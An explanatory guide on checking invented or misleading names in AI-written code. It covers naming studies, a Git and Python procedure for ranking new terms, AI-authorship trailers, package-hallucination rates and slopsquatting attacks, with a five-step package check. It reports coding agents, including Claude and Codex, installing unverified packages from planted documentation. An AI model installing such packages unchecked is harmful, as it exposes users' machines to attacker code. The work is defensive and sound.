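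Placeholder names lower accuracy when the task is harder than choosing between two descriptions. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code fell from 87.3% to 58.7% when uninformative names replaced the originals, according to a summary in Trivedi and Schmitt's *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026).

Misleading names matter less when the surrounding code shows what a variable holds. Shen and colleagues also asked three models what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, using 317 variables whose types were clear from nearby code. Replacing the original names with misleading ones made no significant difference. This fits the shop's examples, where `token_hash` is more dangerous to someone who meets it in another file than to someone looking at the line that creates it.

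Names that people chose can also mislead agents. Pike's main example is a large, old web application whose developers wanted agents to build a new login system. "Login" could mean a username, an active session or a form, and several pieces of code had nearly the same name. The agents kept confusing these things and making false assumptions. Rogers's *Vocabulary Debt* describes an unnamed team whose code used "middleware" for four unrelated systems. When asked about middleware, an AI search tool gave an exact file and line, but for the wrong system. Each story is a single report without measurements.

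### Words that later agents copy

Once a term like "echo budget" is in a project, later agents may copy it, and each new use leaves more to clean up.

One developer has described this happening with comments in a hobby app, part of which they wrote with Claude Opus and Fable over a couple of weekends. After about 30 commits, the main agent began telling its helper agents to match the project's wordy comment style, which Claude itself had introduced. By then, comments outnumbered code almost three to one, and the developer used up a day's token allowance cutting and rewording them. This, too, is a single report, and it concerns comments rather than names. But an agent that mistakes its own earlier style for the project's convention could do the same with its own earlier vocabulary.

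*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models preserve bad names. In this case study, Claude Opus 4.6 turned deliberately obscured code back into readable code, and wrong but plausible names survived. The task is unusual, and the result may not carry over to ordinary projects, where an agent has tests and documentation to compare a name with.

Agents can quickly replace a widespread bad name if it always means the same thing, such as "IV" for `initialVerification`. An undefined invented name is harder to replace, because each agent that copies it has to guess what it means. One may use "echo budget" for the number of times the shop resends an order, and another for the number of seconds it keeps trying. Somebody then has to read every use before replacing any of them.

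### Trials of AI-written code

If names that hinder maintenance were common in AI-written code, we might expect that code to be harder to maintain overall. Trials so far have had mixed results, and none measured the effect of vocabulary separately.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of the results at random and extended it without AI. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes if it had been written with an assistant and 173 minutes if it had not. Neither this difference (p = 0.56) nor the difference in code quality was statistically significant.

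The second phase was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. It also ran in late 2024 and early 2025, before coding agents were common. The assistants mostly worked alongside a developer, who could reject an odd name straight away.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested how well agents maintain code, using 1,377 tasks from real projects. They emptied some functions in each project and had an agent write the missing code. An agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting either from this version or from the human original. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the agents did worse with agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points.

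Names probably explain little of that gap. Patel and colleagues kept the signature of each function they emptied, including its name and parameters, so the agents had few chances to introduce new vocabulary. The clearest warning sign in the code was a change in how it handled errors or invalid input.

Trivedi and Schmitt compared code by how clean it was rather than by who wrote it. They work for SonarSource, which makes the program they used to measure cleanliness. They prepared six pairs of projects. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one broke far more of the program's rules. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 attempts in all. It passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on both, 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, however, it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned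 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Clear naming was only one part of the study's definition of clean code, but one task shows how it can help. The messier version of one project had two functions of several hundred lines each. The cleaner version split each of them into about ten smaller, named functions. An agent working on the cleaner version could search for the function it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on that task than with the messier version.

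*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that, in real projects, developers and agents changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. The AI-generated files may have needed less work, but the study can't rule out that few people used them, or that people left them alone because they were hard to understand.

These results make it unlikely that bad names ruin most AI-written code, but they don't rule out a smaller harm, or a large one limited to a few projects. The experiments also test a single change to code the maintainer hasn't seen before, so an invented term like "echo budget" has no time to spread.

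### When shorthand saves time

According to mcp.directory, several people replied to the Reddit complaints by saying that words such as "footgun" (a feature that makes it easy to harm yourself) are ordinary engineering slang, much older than Claude. The site suggests that a team that already shares the shorthand and prefers speed can leave things as they are.

An invented name can be useful. `Kitbag`, for example, replaces the ten-word phrase "the items of one order that travel in one parcel". A team that mentions it fifty times a week saves a lot of reading and typing, and each new colleague has to learn it only once.

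The saving depends on everyone knowing the word. The Reddit user owned the application and still objected to "IV". Coding agents need a definition more than people do, because a new session typically has only the information in the project and its instructions. A team could use "echo budget" happily for a year and still have agents guess at its meaning in each new session. Writing the definition down once would prevent most of the confusion and keep the saving.

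### Which names do the most harm

No study compares all five kinds of name, so the ranking below is a judgement. Misapplied terms come first because, in the experiments on people and models, names with wrong meanings led to wrong answers more often than meaningless names did. An undefined coinage falls somewhere between misapplied terms and meaningless names. For example, "echo budget" is vague but still suggests something to a reader who knows about error budgets.

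| Harm | Kind of name | What usually goes wrong | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most) | Misapplied term | A reader trusts the name and does the wrong thing | Late, often only after an accident |
| 2 | Undefined coinage | Searches fail, settings get duplicated and fixes miss some places | Weeks or months later, and more often as the word spreads |
| 3 | False reference | The installation or the program fails | At installation, or when the line first runs |
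| 4 | Local term | A newcomer has to look it up | On first reading |
| 5 (least) | Established term | A beginner may have to look it up | On first reading |

An individual name can do more or less harm than others of its kind. A false reference is far more serious if an attacker has registered the invented package, or if the reference is in code that rarely runs, such as the shop's code for handling failed refunds. A local term with several meanings, like "login" in Pike's example, can do as much harm as a misapplied term.

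## How to list the names that need checking

Even a small project contains thousands of names, too many to look up, so a maintainer first needs a short list of the doubtful ones. The procedure below works on a whole repository (a project's files and their history) or on a single change. The commands are for projects that use Git, the most common program for recording that history. Git stores each saved change as a commit, with an author, a date and a message.

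### Step 1: collect the names

Different kinds of name turn up in different places.

| Where to look | What to collect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Import lines, and dependency files such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json` | Packages | `requests` |
| Calls into those packages | Library features | `requests.post_json` |
| Configuration files | Keys, the names of settings | `testpaths` |
| Scripts | Command-line flags, the options typed after a command | `--retry-all-errors` |
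| Scripts and start-up code | Environment variables, settings that a program reads from the system | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` |
| The project's own code | Identifiers | `ECHO_BUDGET` |
| Comments and documents | Technical words and phrases | "echo budget" |

For a single change, only the added lines need checking, and `git diff` marks these with a plus sign. In Python, the built-in `ast` module can list imports, calls and identifiers more reliably than a text search. It discards comments, so those need a separate pass with the `tokenize` module.

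### Step 2: split compound names into words

The next step is to split identifiers into words, so that `ECHO_BUDGET`, `echoBudget` and "echo budget" count as the same phrase. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) reports that identifiers make up about 70% of source code. Developers almost always mark word boundaries in them with capitals or underscores, so a simple rule can split most identifiers.

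Names such as `httprequest` have no visible boundary between words. *Splitting source code identifiers using Bidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) estimates that rules based on capitals and underscores fail on up to 7.5% of identifiers, and that 15% of the rest still contain a part that could be split further. *Can Identifier Splitting Improve Open-Vocabulary Language Model of Code?* (2022) explains that a program called Ronin handles harder cases with extra rules and a table of frequent words. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) reports using Ronin on tests for SAP's HANA database, where the code mixed several styles of capitalization.

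Splitting identifiers can also hide the names we want to find. A splitter might turn `kitbag` into "kit" and "bag", and "echo budget" is suspicious only as a pair. So it makes sense to keep each full identifier alongside its parts, and to count pairs of adjacent words as well as single words.

### Step 3: remove what is already accounted for

Language keywords such as `def` and `return` can come off the list first. Static analysis, which checks code without running it, can then remove the names of many library features. If a type checker traces `requests.post` to a definition in the installed package, that name can come off the list. The checker will find no definition for `requests.post_json`, so that name stays on the list.

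This shortcut is not safe for every name. A type checker can find where the project sets `ECHO_BUDGET`, but that doesn't show what "echo budget" means, so the words in the project's own identifiers should stay on the list. Package names should stay too, because an import works if anything with that name is installed, including an attacker's package.

The next step is to remove terms that the project's glossary defines, such as "kitbag", and words that the project used regularly before agents wrote for it. An older version of the project serves as the reference text for those earlier words, and one from the end of 2024 is a reasonable starting point. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found no traces of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or Cursor's agent mode in a collection of more than 180 million repositories as it stood in December 2024. But a few earlier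 agents were already in use, and autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot had been suggesting code since 2021, so even a version from 2024 may contain some AI-written text.

Git can search an old version without restoring it. If the shop labelled its last release of 2024 `v1.4`, this command shows which files in that release contain "clique" and on how many lines:

```
git grep -i --count "clique" v1.4
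```

Ten earlier uses is a sensible minimum for removing a word from the list, since a single use may have been a typing error or a passing remark. Words with fewer than ten can go on to the ranking.

### Step 4: rank the rest

Every name that points outside the project, such as an unresolved library feature, needs checking, so these names don't need ranking. There are far more words from identifiers, comments and documents, and a simple ratio from terminology extraction, the automatic search for a field's technical terms, can rank them.

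The ratio rests on the idea that a technical term is relatively more common in texts from its own field than in general language. *Extracting domain-specific terms using contextual word embeddings* (2025) applies the same idea to Slovene. *ATR4S* (2016), which describes a set of term-finding programs, calls the ratio "Weirdness" and takes its general language from a collection of historical American English. Here, the text added since the reference version takes the place of the field's texts, and the reference version takes the place of general language:

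ratio = (count in new text / size of new text) / (count in reference text / size of reference text)

If the older text never uses a word, the formula divides by zero. Adding one to each count prevents this. Suppose the shop has gained 60,000 words since `v1.4`, which contained 90,000, and "clique" appears 18 times in the new text and never in the old. The ratio is then:

((18 + 1) / 60,000) / ((0 + 1) / 90,000) = 28.5

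A ratio of 1 means the word is about as common as before. Dividing by the sizes of the texts makes the ratio easier to interpret, but *ATR4S* points out that it doesn't change the order of the list, because it multiplies every ratio by the same number (here, 1.5).

The following Python code splits names at capitals and underscores, counts the words and calculates the ratio:

```python
import re
from collections import Counter

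def count_words(text):
    parts = re.findall(r"[A-Z]+(?![a-z])|[A-Z]?[a-z]+", text)
    return Counter(part.lower() for part in parts)

def ratio(word, new, old):
    new_share = (new[word] + 1) / new.total()
    old_share = (old[word] + 1) / old.total()
    return new_share / old_share
```

Here, `new` and `old` are the results of running `count_words` on the two texts. The code handles only single words in unaccented letters, but the same formula works for pairs. With made-up counts, the top of the shop's list might look like this:

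| Word or pair | New text | Reference text | Ratio | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clique | 18 | 0 | 28.5 | A term from graph theory |
| echo budget | 6 | 0 | 10.5 | None found |
| lithium | 5 | 0 | 9.0 | The warehouse has banned lithium batteries |
| manifest | 11 | 3 | 4.5 | A shipping term for a list of contents |

Only "echo budget" is invented. In graph theory, a clique is a set of points in which every pair is linked. The word would be right for a group of products if customers often buy every pair of them together, but not for just any group. The ratio is the same in both cases, because it measures how new a word is to the project, not whether it is correct. New features bring new words, so a healthy project will always have some high ratios.

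A word that appears once in the new text and never in the old has a ratio of only 3.0, so the ranking favours words that have already spread, which take the most work to replace. *ATR4S* includes a related measure that gives more weight to words found in many documents. By the same logic, a word used in ten files deserves attention before one repeated ten times in a single file.

Ranking adds little for a single change of a few hundred words, where a coined term may appear only once. Listing every word and word pair that is missing from the older text is simpler. A team can automate part of this with a spelling or terminology linter, which compares text with a word list.

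### When a word first appeared

Knowing when a word arrived helps a maintainer find the change that introduced it, and perhaps someone who remembers why. This command lists the relevant commits, oldest first:

```
git log --reverse --oneline -S "clique"
```

The `-S` option selects commits that changed how many times the text occurs in a file, so the first result is normally the one that introduced the word. In an example from Git's documentation, a search of Git's own code for `ZLIB_BUF_MAX` finds two commits, one that introduced the name in June 2011 and one that later modified the line.

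As *Searching for and navigating Git commits* warns, `-S` distinguishes capitals from small letters, so a search for "clique" will miss `Clique`. A broader search can catch "echo budget", `echo_budget`, `ECHO_BUDGET` and `echoBudget` together:

```
git log --reverse --oneline -i --pickaxe-regex -S "echo[ _]?budget"
```

A commit that rewrites a comment but keeps the phrase won't appear, because the number of occurrences stays the same. For such cases, Git's manual recommends `-G`, which finds any added or removed line that matches. If somebody copied the project into Git after years of work elsewhere, the first result may show only the date of the copy.

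### What commit messages prove about AI authorship

The commit that introduced a word may also indicate whether an agent wrote it. By default, Claude Code ends its commit messages with a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", which programmers call a trailer. This command finds those commits:

```
git log -i --grep "co-authored-by:.*claude"
```

The `-i` option, which ignores case, matters because agents also write "Co-Authored-By", as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports. Searching by author alone would miss most of Claude's commits. Of the 850,157 Claude Code commits that Khosravani and Mockus found in data up to late 2025, only 3.3% had Claude's own account as the author.

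A trailer is fairly good evidence that an agent took part. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of commits with agents' signatures by hand and found that 75.0% were genuine in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. Of the 146 genuine commits, seven were written by people and credited an agent only as co-author. Some trailers are false, though. In *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, TechRadar reports that Microsoft's VS Code editor had credited Copilot in commits by developers who hadn't used it. In version 1.119, Microsoft reversed the change that caused this.

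A missing trailer is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, report that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had none in their commits. Developers can turn signing off, and some projects instruct agents never to sign. Autocomplete suggestions leave no trace. Signatures can also disappear when a team combines several commits into one. Khosravani and Mockus think this is why they found only 843 commits signed by OpenAI's Codex, while another dataset listed 814,522 of its pull requests (proposed changes that others can review).

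An agent instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` shows that somebody prepared a project for an agent, but not that the agent wrote any of it. Of 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had commits with Claude's signature. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), which covers five tools, found AI-signed commits in 3,392 of 4,738 configured projects, or 72%. Some of the remaining projects may use agents without signing the commits.

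Trailers may not identify the model either. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the Linux kernel's required tag from the agent's name and model version to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave companies free advertising and added little useful information.

Even an accurate trailer describes the whole commit, so it doesn't show where a particular name came from. An agent may have copied "clique" from the developer's request, or a developer may have picked it up in a chat and typed it by hand. Trailers can help a maintainer choose a reference version or decide which commits to read first, but they can't establish whether a name is sound.

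### Names that escape the list

The ranking misses ordinary words with new meanings. Suppose the shop used "hash" correctly 11 times before it started using agents, and the new text uses it seven times, including in `token_hash`. The ratio is 1.0, and step 3 would already have removed the word. *Mining Worse and Better Opinions* (2017) notes that a field's terminology includes words that have a special meaning in that field, such as "monotonous" in mathematics. A frequency count might show that such a word has become more common, but not that its meaning has changed.

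This is a serious gap, because misapplied terms probably do the most harm. One remedy is to keep a short list of words whose meaning other programmers will rely on, such as "hash", "encrypted", "idempotent" and "read-only". Any new identifier or comment containing one of these words goes on the list of names to check, however common the word is.

The ratio also fails if the reference text already contains the invented names. If the shop's reference version contained four uses of "echo budget", the ratio for the pair would fall from 10.5 to 2.1. An earlier reference version would fix this, but some projects don't have one. Khosravani and Mockus studied 28 projects that used an agent called OpenHands and found that 19 had adopted it within 30 days of starting.

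A project written by agents from the start needs a reference text from elsewhere. The shop could use any help pages, staff emails and product requirements that people wrote, plus the code of an older project in the same language. "Kitbag" would probably appear in the emails, and common programming words in the older code. Many legitimate names would still look new, so the list would be longer and the ranking less useful. A maintainer could start with the names that appear in the most files and add definitions to the glossary, which would shorten the next list.

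## How to check package names

Package names are the first to check, because installing a package can run its code immediately. Relying only on a registry lookup can lead you to accept the wrong package or reject correct code. A safer check has five steps and takes a few minutes per name. How often it will catch a problem depends on how often models invent packages, and the published rates are not all measured the same way.

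### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of invented package names, covering 16 models and 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models recommended 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these did not exist in PyPI or npm. OpenAI's three GPT models invented 5.2% of their packages, while the other models, all freely available, invented 21.7%. On average, the models invented 21.3% of packages for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python.

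Most of these names came from follow-up questions rather than from the code. Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. The 19.7% therefore mainly measures how often a model names a nonexistent package when asked for a list.

The researchers avoided import lines because an import line names a module, a unit of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. In Python, `import cv2` loads a module from the package `opencv-python`, and `import yaml` loads one from `PyYAML`. Anyone who looks up `cv2` as a package may wrongly conclude that the model made it up.

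In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and took the package names from install commands and import lines. In May, he reported that 4.62–6.10% of package mentions were invented and that all five models had invented 127 of the same names. In November, after checking the names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, he lowered the range to 3.63–5.02% and the number of shared names to 104.

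A study can easily overcount invented package names. Churilov's corrections reduced the count for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were correct import lines whose module and package had different names. Another 51 referred to packages that already existed but were missing from his older list, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

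| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package | Responses with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate per response. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and a response without code can't contain a package name.

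Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate of invented package names was 3.59% in the earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues. But Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked for lists of packages, while Churilov read the names from responses, so the comparison can't show whether models have improved. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

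Neither study tested coding agents that can look up a package before naming it. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) describes collecting 121 install commands that his own agents had proposed in August 2026 and finding 34 different package names. The only one missing from the registries was a package he had written but never published. One developer's records can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that agents doing routine work may rarely invent packages.

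Other studies report higher rates, partly because of what they count. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Without a correction for modules that come with Python, the figure would have been 32.3%. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts real packages as invented if they were first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about them.

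### The Rust study

Rust programmers call their packages crates. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a test of six models on 2,794 programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, GitHub projects and descriptions of popular crates. The three commercial models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, all from 2025. Of the 48,494 crate references extracted from the code, 10,779 (22.23%) were flagged because their names matched no known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%.

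Of the flagged references, 45.47% were to modules in Rust's standard library, which comes with the language. The most common was `thread`, with 1,086 occurrences. Zheng and colleagues interpret these as cases where the model mistook a module for a crate, but some may be correct code. Their extraction rules pick up the name before a double colon, as in `tokio::spawn`. They would also pick up `thread` from `thread::spawn`, which is correct Rust if an earlier line is `use std::thread;`.

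Other entries look even more like extraction errors. The ten most frequent names include `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Without the first "t", these are the ordinary Rust types `RefCell`, `u32`, `TcpListener`, `HashSet` and `Poll`. Six models are unlikely to have added the same stray letter, but a program that misread `\t`, the usual code for a tab, could have produced all five names. The 22.23% may therefore be too high, though the published figures don't show by how much.

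Zheng and colleagues also measured how closely the flagged names resembled real crates, leaving out the standard-library modules. They counted edits, where one edit adds, removes or replaces a single character. For example, `tabula` is three edits from `tabula-py`. In 86.48% of 13,332 occurrences, the name was within five edits of a real crate. The main test flagged only 10,779 references, so the two counts can't describe the same set.

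Five edits is also a loose limit, because five replacements can turn any five-letter name into any other. Churilov found even two edits too loose. PyPI and npm have so many names that 81 of his 104 shared names were within two edits of a registered package, so he lowered the limit to one. In the Rust study, 40.78% of occurrences were within one or two edits of a real crate.

Many flagged names differed from real crate names only by a missing hyphen, such as `tokentree` for `token-tree` and `servicebuilder` for `service-builder`. The extraction may be partly responsible here too, because `TokenTree` and `ServiceBuilder` are types in Rust libraries, and in lower case they look like crate names with the hyphen missing.

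Changing the prompt helped only a little. When Zheng and colleagues told three freely available models to check their crate names and try again if necessary, the rates fell by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Giving the models five relevant crates and a list of standard-library modules changed the rates by anywhere from a 1.9-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. No prompt could remove any flagged names that come from extraction errors.

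An invented crate name in Rust source code also can't install anything by itself. Rust's package manager downloads only what the project lists in its `Cargo.toml` file, so the names there need the most careful check.

### Names that models repeat

A spelling check against well-known packages would miss most of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues collected. Only 13.4% were within two edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the names, so it matters which registry we search. Only 0.17% were packages that had once existed on PyPI.

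Models often repeat the same invented package name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced a nonexistent package and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. If a reviewer asks a model the same question again and gets the same package, that is little evidence that the package exists.

Agreement between models isn't much better evidence that a package exists. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. But all five models that Churilov tested, from four companies, invented the same 104 names. He suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and posts, some of which refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. Fifty-four of the 104 names were one edit away from the name of a registered package.

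Models can sometimes detect package names they invented. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, and three were right more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to label every name valid. Even the better models made enough mistakes that their answers can't replace checking the package itself.

### How attackers use invented names

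Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent, so that people or agents install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. An attacker asks models for code, notes which of the packages it uses don't exist, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. When a model later suggests the same package to someone else, the install command works and installs the attacker's code. Research from July 2026 calls related attacks "HalluSquatting".

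A malicious package can do harm even if it is never used. OSV's *MAL-2026-7020* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes an npm package called `react-v17` that posed as the popular library `react`. Its code ran during installation and collected details about the user and the computer. The entry doesn't link the name to a language model, but a model or a hurried programmer might write a name like this.

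The best-documented case of an invented package name spreading is harmless. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes registering `react-codeshift` on npm on January 14, 2026. Nobody had published a package with that name before, yet 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to run it. The name seems to combine `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting code automatically.

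Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the instructions to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 AI-written "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. About 100 of the 237 repositories were direct copies of that project, and one user had put the file into more than 30 of their own projects. The instructions therefore appear in 237 repositories because one invention was copied many times.

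The instructions used `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package if necessary and then runs it. Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automatic copying and security scans. Over the next five days, it had one to four downloads a day. He believes these later downloads came from agents following the instructions, but download counts don't identify who downloaded the package.

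According to Aikido, a researcher named Lanyado ran an earlier test after noticing that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, although the real tool had a different install command. He published an empty package under the invented name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

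Attacks through invented names appear to be less common than these stories might suggest. Churilov followed 2,282 names that the five models in his study had invented, and found that somebody had registered 25 of them, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one had carried malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names to protect people.

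Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident on April 30, so he could also test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. By November 7, somebody had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Some risky names were already in use before the models suggested them. Churilov found that the models continued to recommend at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages, even after the registries removed those packages.

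### Why a registry lookup is not enough

Suppose the shop wants to read tables from its suppliers' PDF price lists, and an agent proposes `pip install tabula`. The command works, but when Schipper looked up `tabula` on PyPI in September 2026, it was a program that formats tables as plain text, last updated in 2012. The tool that reads tables from PDFs is `tabula-py`. Similarly, `haystack` is a tool for finding data structures in a computer's memory, while people who build applications with language models usually want `haystack-ai`.

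Raj and Sahu argue in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) that such cases are common. They tested small models that people can run on their own computers, using 300 prompts, 105 of them designed to provoke mistakes. Their program flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations, and about half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI.

That share is probably too high, for much the same reason that Churilov revised his figures. Raj and Sahu took names from import lines as well as install commands, and `import tabula` is correct for someone who has installed `tabula-py`. The same is true of `pil`, `faiss`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags on names that existed. The study also didn't show that any of the flagged packages were malicious.

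`import tabula` is harmless if the right package is installed. The risk arises when the import fails and a person or an agent runs `pip install tabula`, assuming that the package has the same name as the module.

A lookup can also fail for a valid name. `@ember/service` has no npm entry because it is part of the main package of Ember, a web application framework. Outsiders can't register the name, since the Ember organisation controls every npm name that begins with `@ember/`. Private packages, such as the one Schipper wrote, are also missing from public registries, but they can be looked up in the company's own registry. It also helps to check that the install command can't fall back on the public registry, where an attacker could register the same name.

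Finding a package name in a company's documentation also doesn't prove that the package exists. In July 2025, Eriksen followed the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and got an error because the package `mikro-orm-esm` did not exist. He says he would have approved the installation without thinking if somebody had registered the name.

The problem also affects documentation written for agents. Many websites now have a file called `llms.txt`, which lists their important pages for language models. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026).

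*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology firms and other big companies. The researchers found 8,265 files, 120 of which, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

The researchers then registered a few of the names and published packages that reported back when they ran. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other companies. The reports also recorded which programs had started the installations, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and another agent called Hermes. This is stronger evidence than Eriksen's download counts that agents install unverified packages.

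A language model may not have invented the names in those files, but installing the packages is just as dangerous either way. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed or abandoned packages and copying errors as other possible sources of the names.

### The five-step check

The check should happen before any installation. These commands show information from PyPI, npm and crates.io without installing the package:

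```
pip index versions tabula
npm view react-codeshift time maintainers repository
cargo info serde
```

`pip index versions` lists only a Python package's version numbers, so readers have to get other information from the package's PyPI page. `pip download` is not a safe alternative, because it can run a package's own code while preparing the files.

1. Find the exact name in the project's own documentation. Start with the tool the code needs and find its official site or repository without using a link from the model. The documentation for the PDF tool gives the name `tabula-py`, so the agent's suggestion fails at this step. `react-codeshift` would fail too, because the real tools have other names. This step misses mistakes in the documentation itself, such as `mikro-orm-esm`. It can also miss a deliberate fake. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*,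 warn that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up imitation repositories.

2. Follow the link from the registry to the source repository, then look for the package's name there. The second half matters because whoever publishes a package can usually link to any repository they like. For a Python project, the name should be in a file such as `pyproject.toml`, and for JavaScript in `package.json`. This step can catch a stranger's package that merely links to a famous project. It misses a real package that an attacker has taken over. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, reports that several versions of a real npm package contained malware in August 2026, even though they had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built.

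3. Check the package's age and release history. A useful comparison is between the date of the first release and the end of the model's training data. If the package is newer and the agent didn't search the web, the model can't have learned about it, so the match may mean that somebody registered an invented name. A single release from last week is another warning sign. This step can't tell a genuine new package from a fake one, and an attacker can wait for a package to age. An old package can also be the wrong one. `tabula` has been on PyPI since at least 2012, so its age alone wouldn't rule it out, though 14 years without an update should make anyone hesitate.

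4. See who maintains it. The accounts should match those behind the project's repository or its other packages. Raj and Sahu trained a program to spot suspicious packages from ten features, and two of these, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provided 82% of the signal. A simple rule using just those two worked as well as the full program. But many good packages have only one maintainer, and the program also flagged `taskgraph`, a name that belongs to a Mozilla project. This step also misses stolen accounts, since the names on the page stay the same.

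5. Make sure the package does the job. Read its description and, for anything unfamiliar, some of its source code in the repository. A minute with the description of `tabula` is enough to see that it doesn't read PDFs. The functions that the code calls should exist too, which requires a separate check of the library's features. This step misses a package that does what it promises and also steals passwords. Searching a malware database such as OSV helps with known cases, but not with an attack that nobody has reported yet.

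If a name fails, its replacement needs the same check, even if the correction looks obvious. The shop would need to repeat the steps with `tabula-py`. Searching the rest of the project for the rejected name, including scripts, documentation and agents' instruction files, is also worthwhile, because an agent that finds `pip install tabula` in an old setup guide may run it again.

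## How to check functions, parameters and settings

The right package may still lack the function that the code calls. Automated checks can settle many such cases in seconds. A type checker looks up each name in the library's definitions, a one-line import test shows whether a function exists in the installed version, and a test run shows whether the call works. Settings are harder to check, because many programs ignore names they don't recognise.

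### Two invented names and their errors

Suppose an agent replaces the shop's call to the nonexistent `requests.post_json` with this line:

```python
return requests.post(WAREHOUSE_URL, json=kitbag.items, retries=3)
```

The function is now real, but it has no `retries` parameter. Python and two type checkers, mypy and Pyright, report the mistakes as follows, though the wording varies between versions:

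| Tool | `requests.post_json(...)` | `requests.post(..., retries=3)` |
|---|---|---|
| mypy | `Module has no attribute "post_json"` | `Unexpected keyword argument "retries" for "post"` |
| Pyright | `"post_json" is not a known attribute of module "requests"` | `No parameter named "retries"` |
| Python, when the line runs | `AttributeError: module 'requests' has no attribute 'post_json'` | `TypeError: Session.request() got an unexpected keyword argument 'retries'` |

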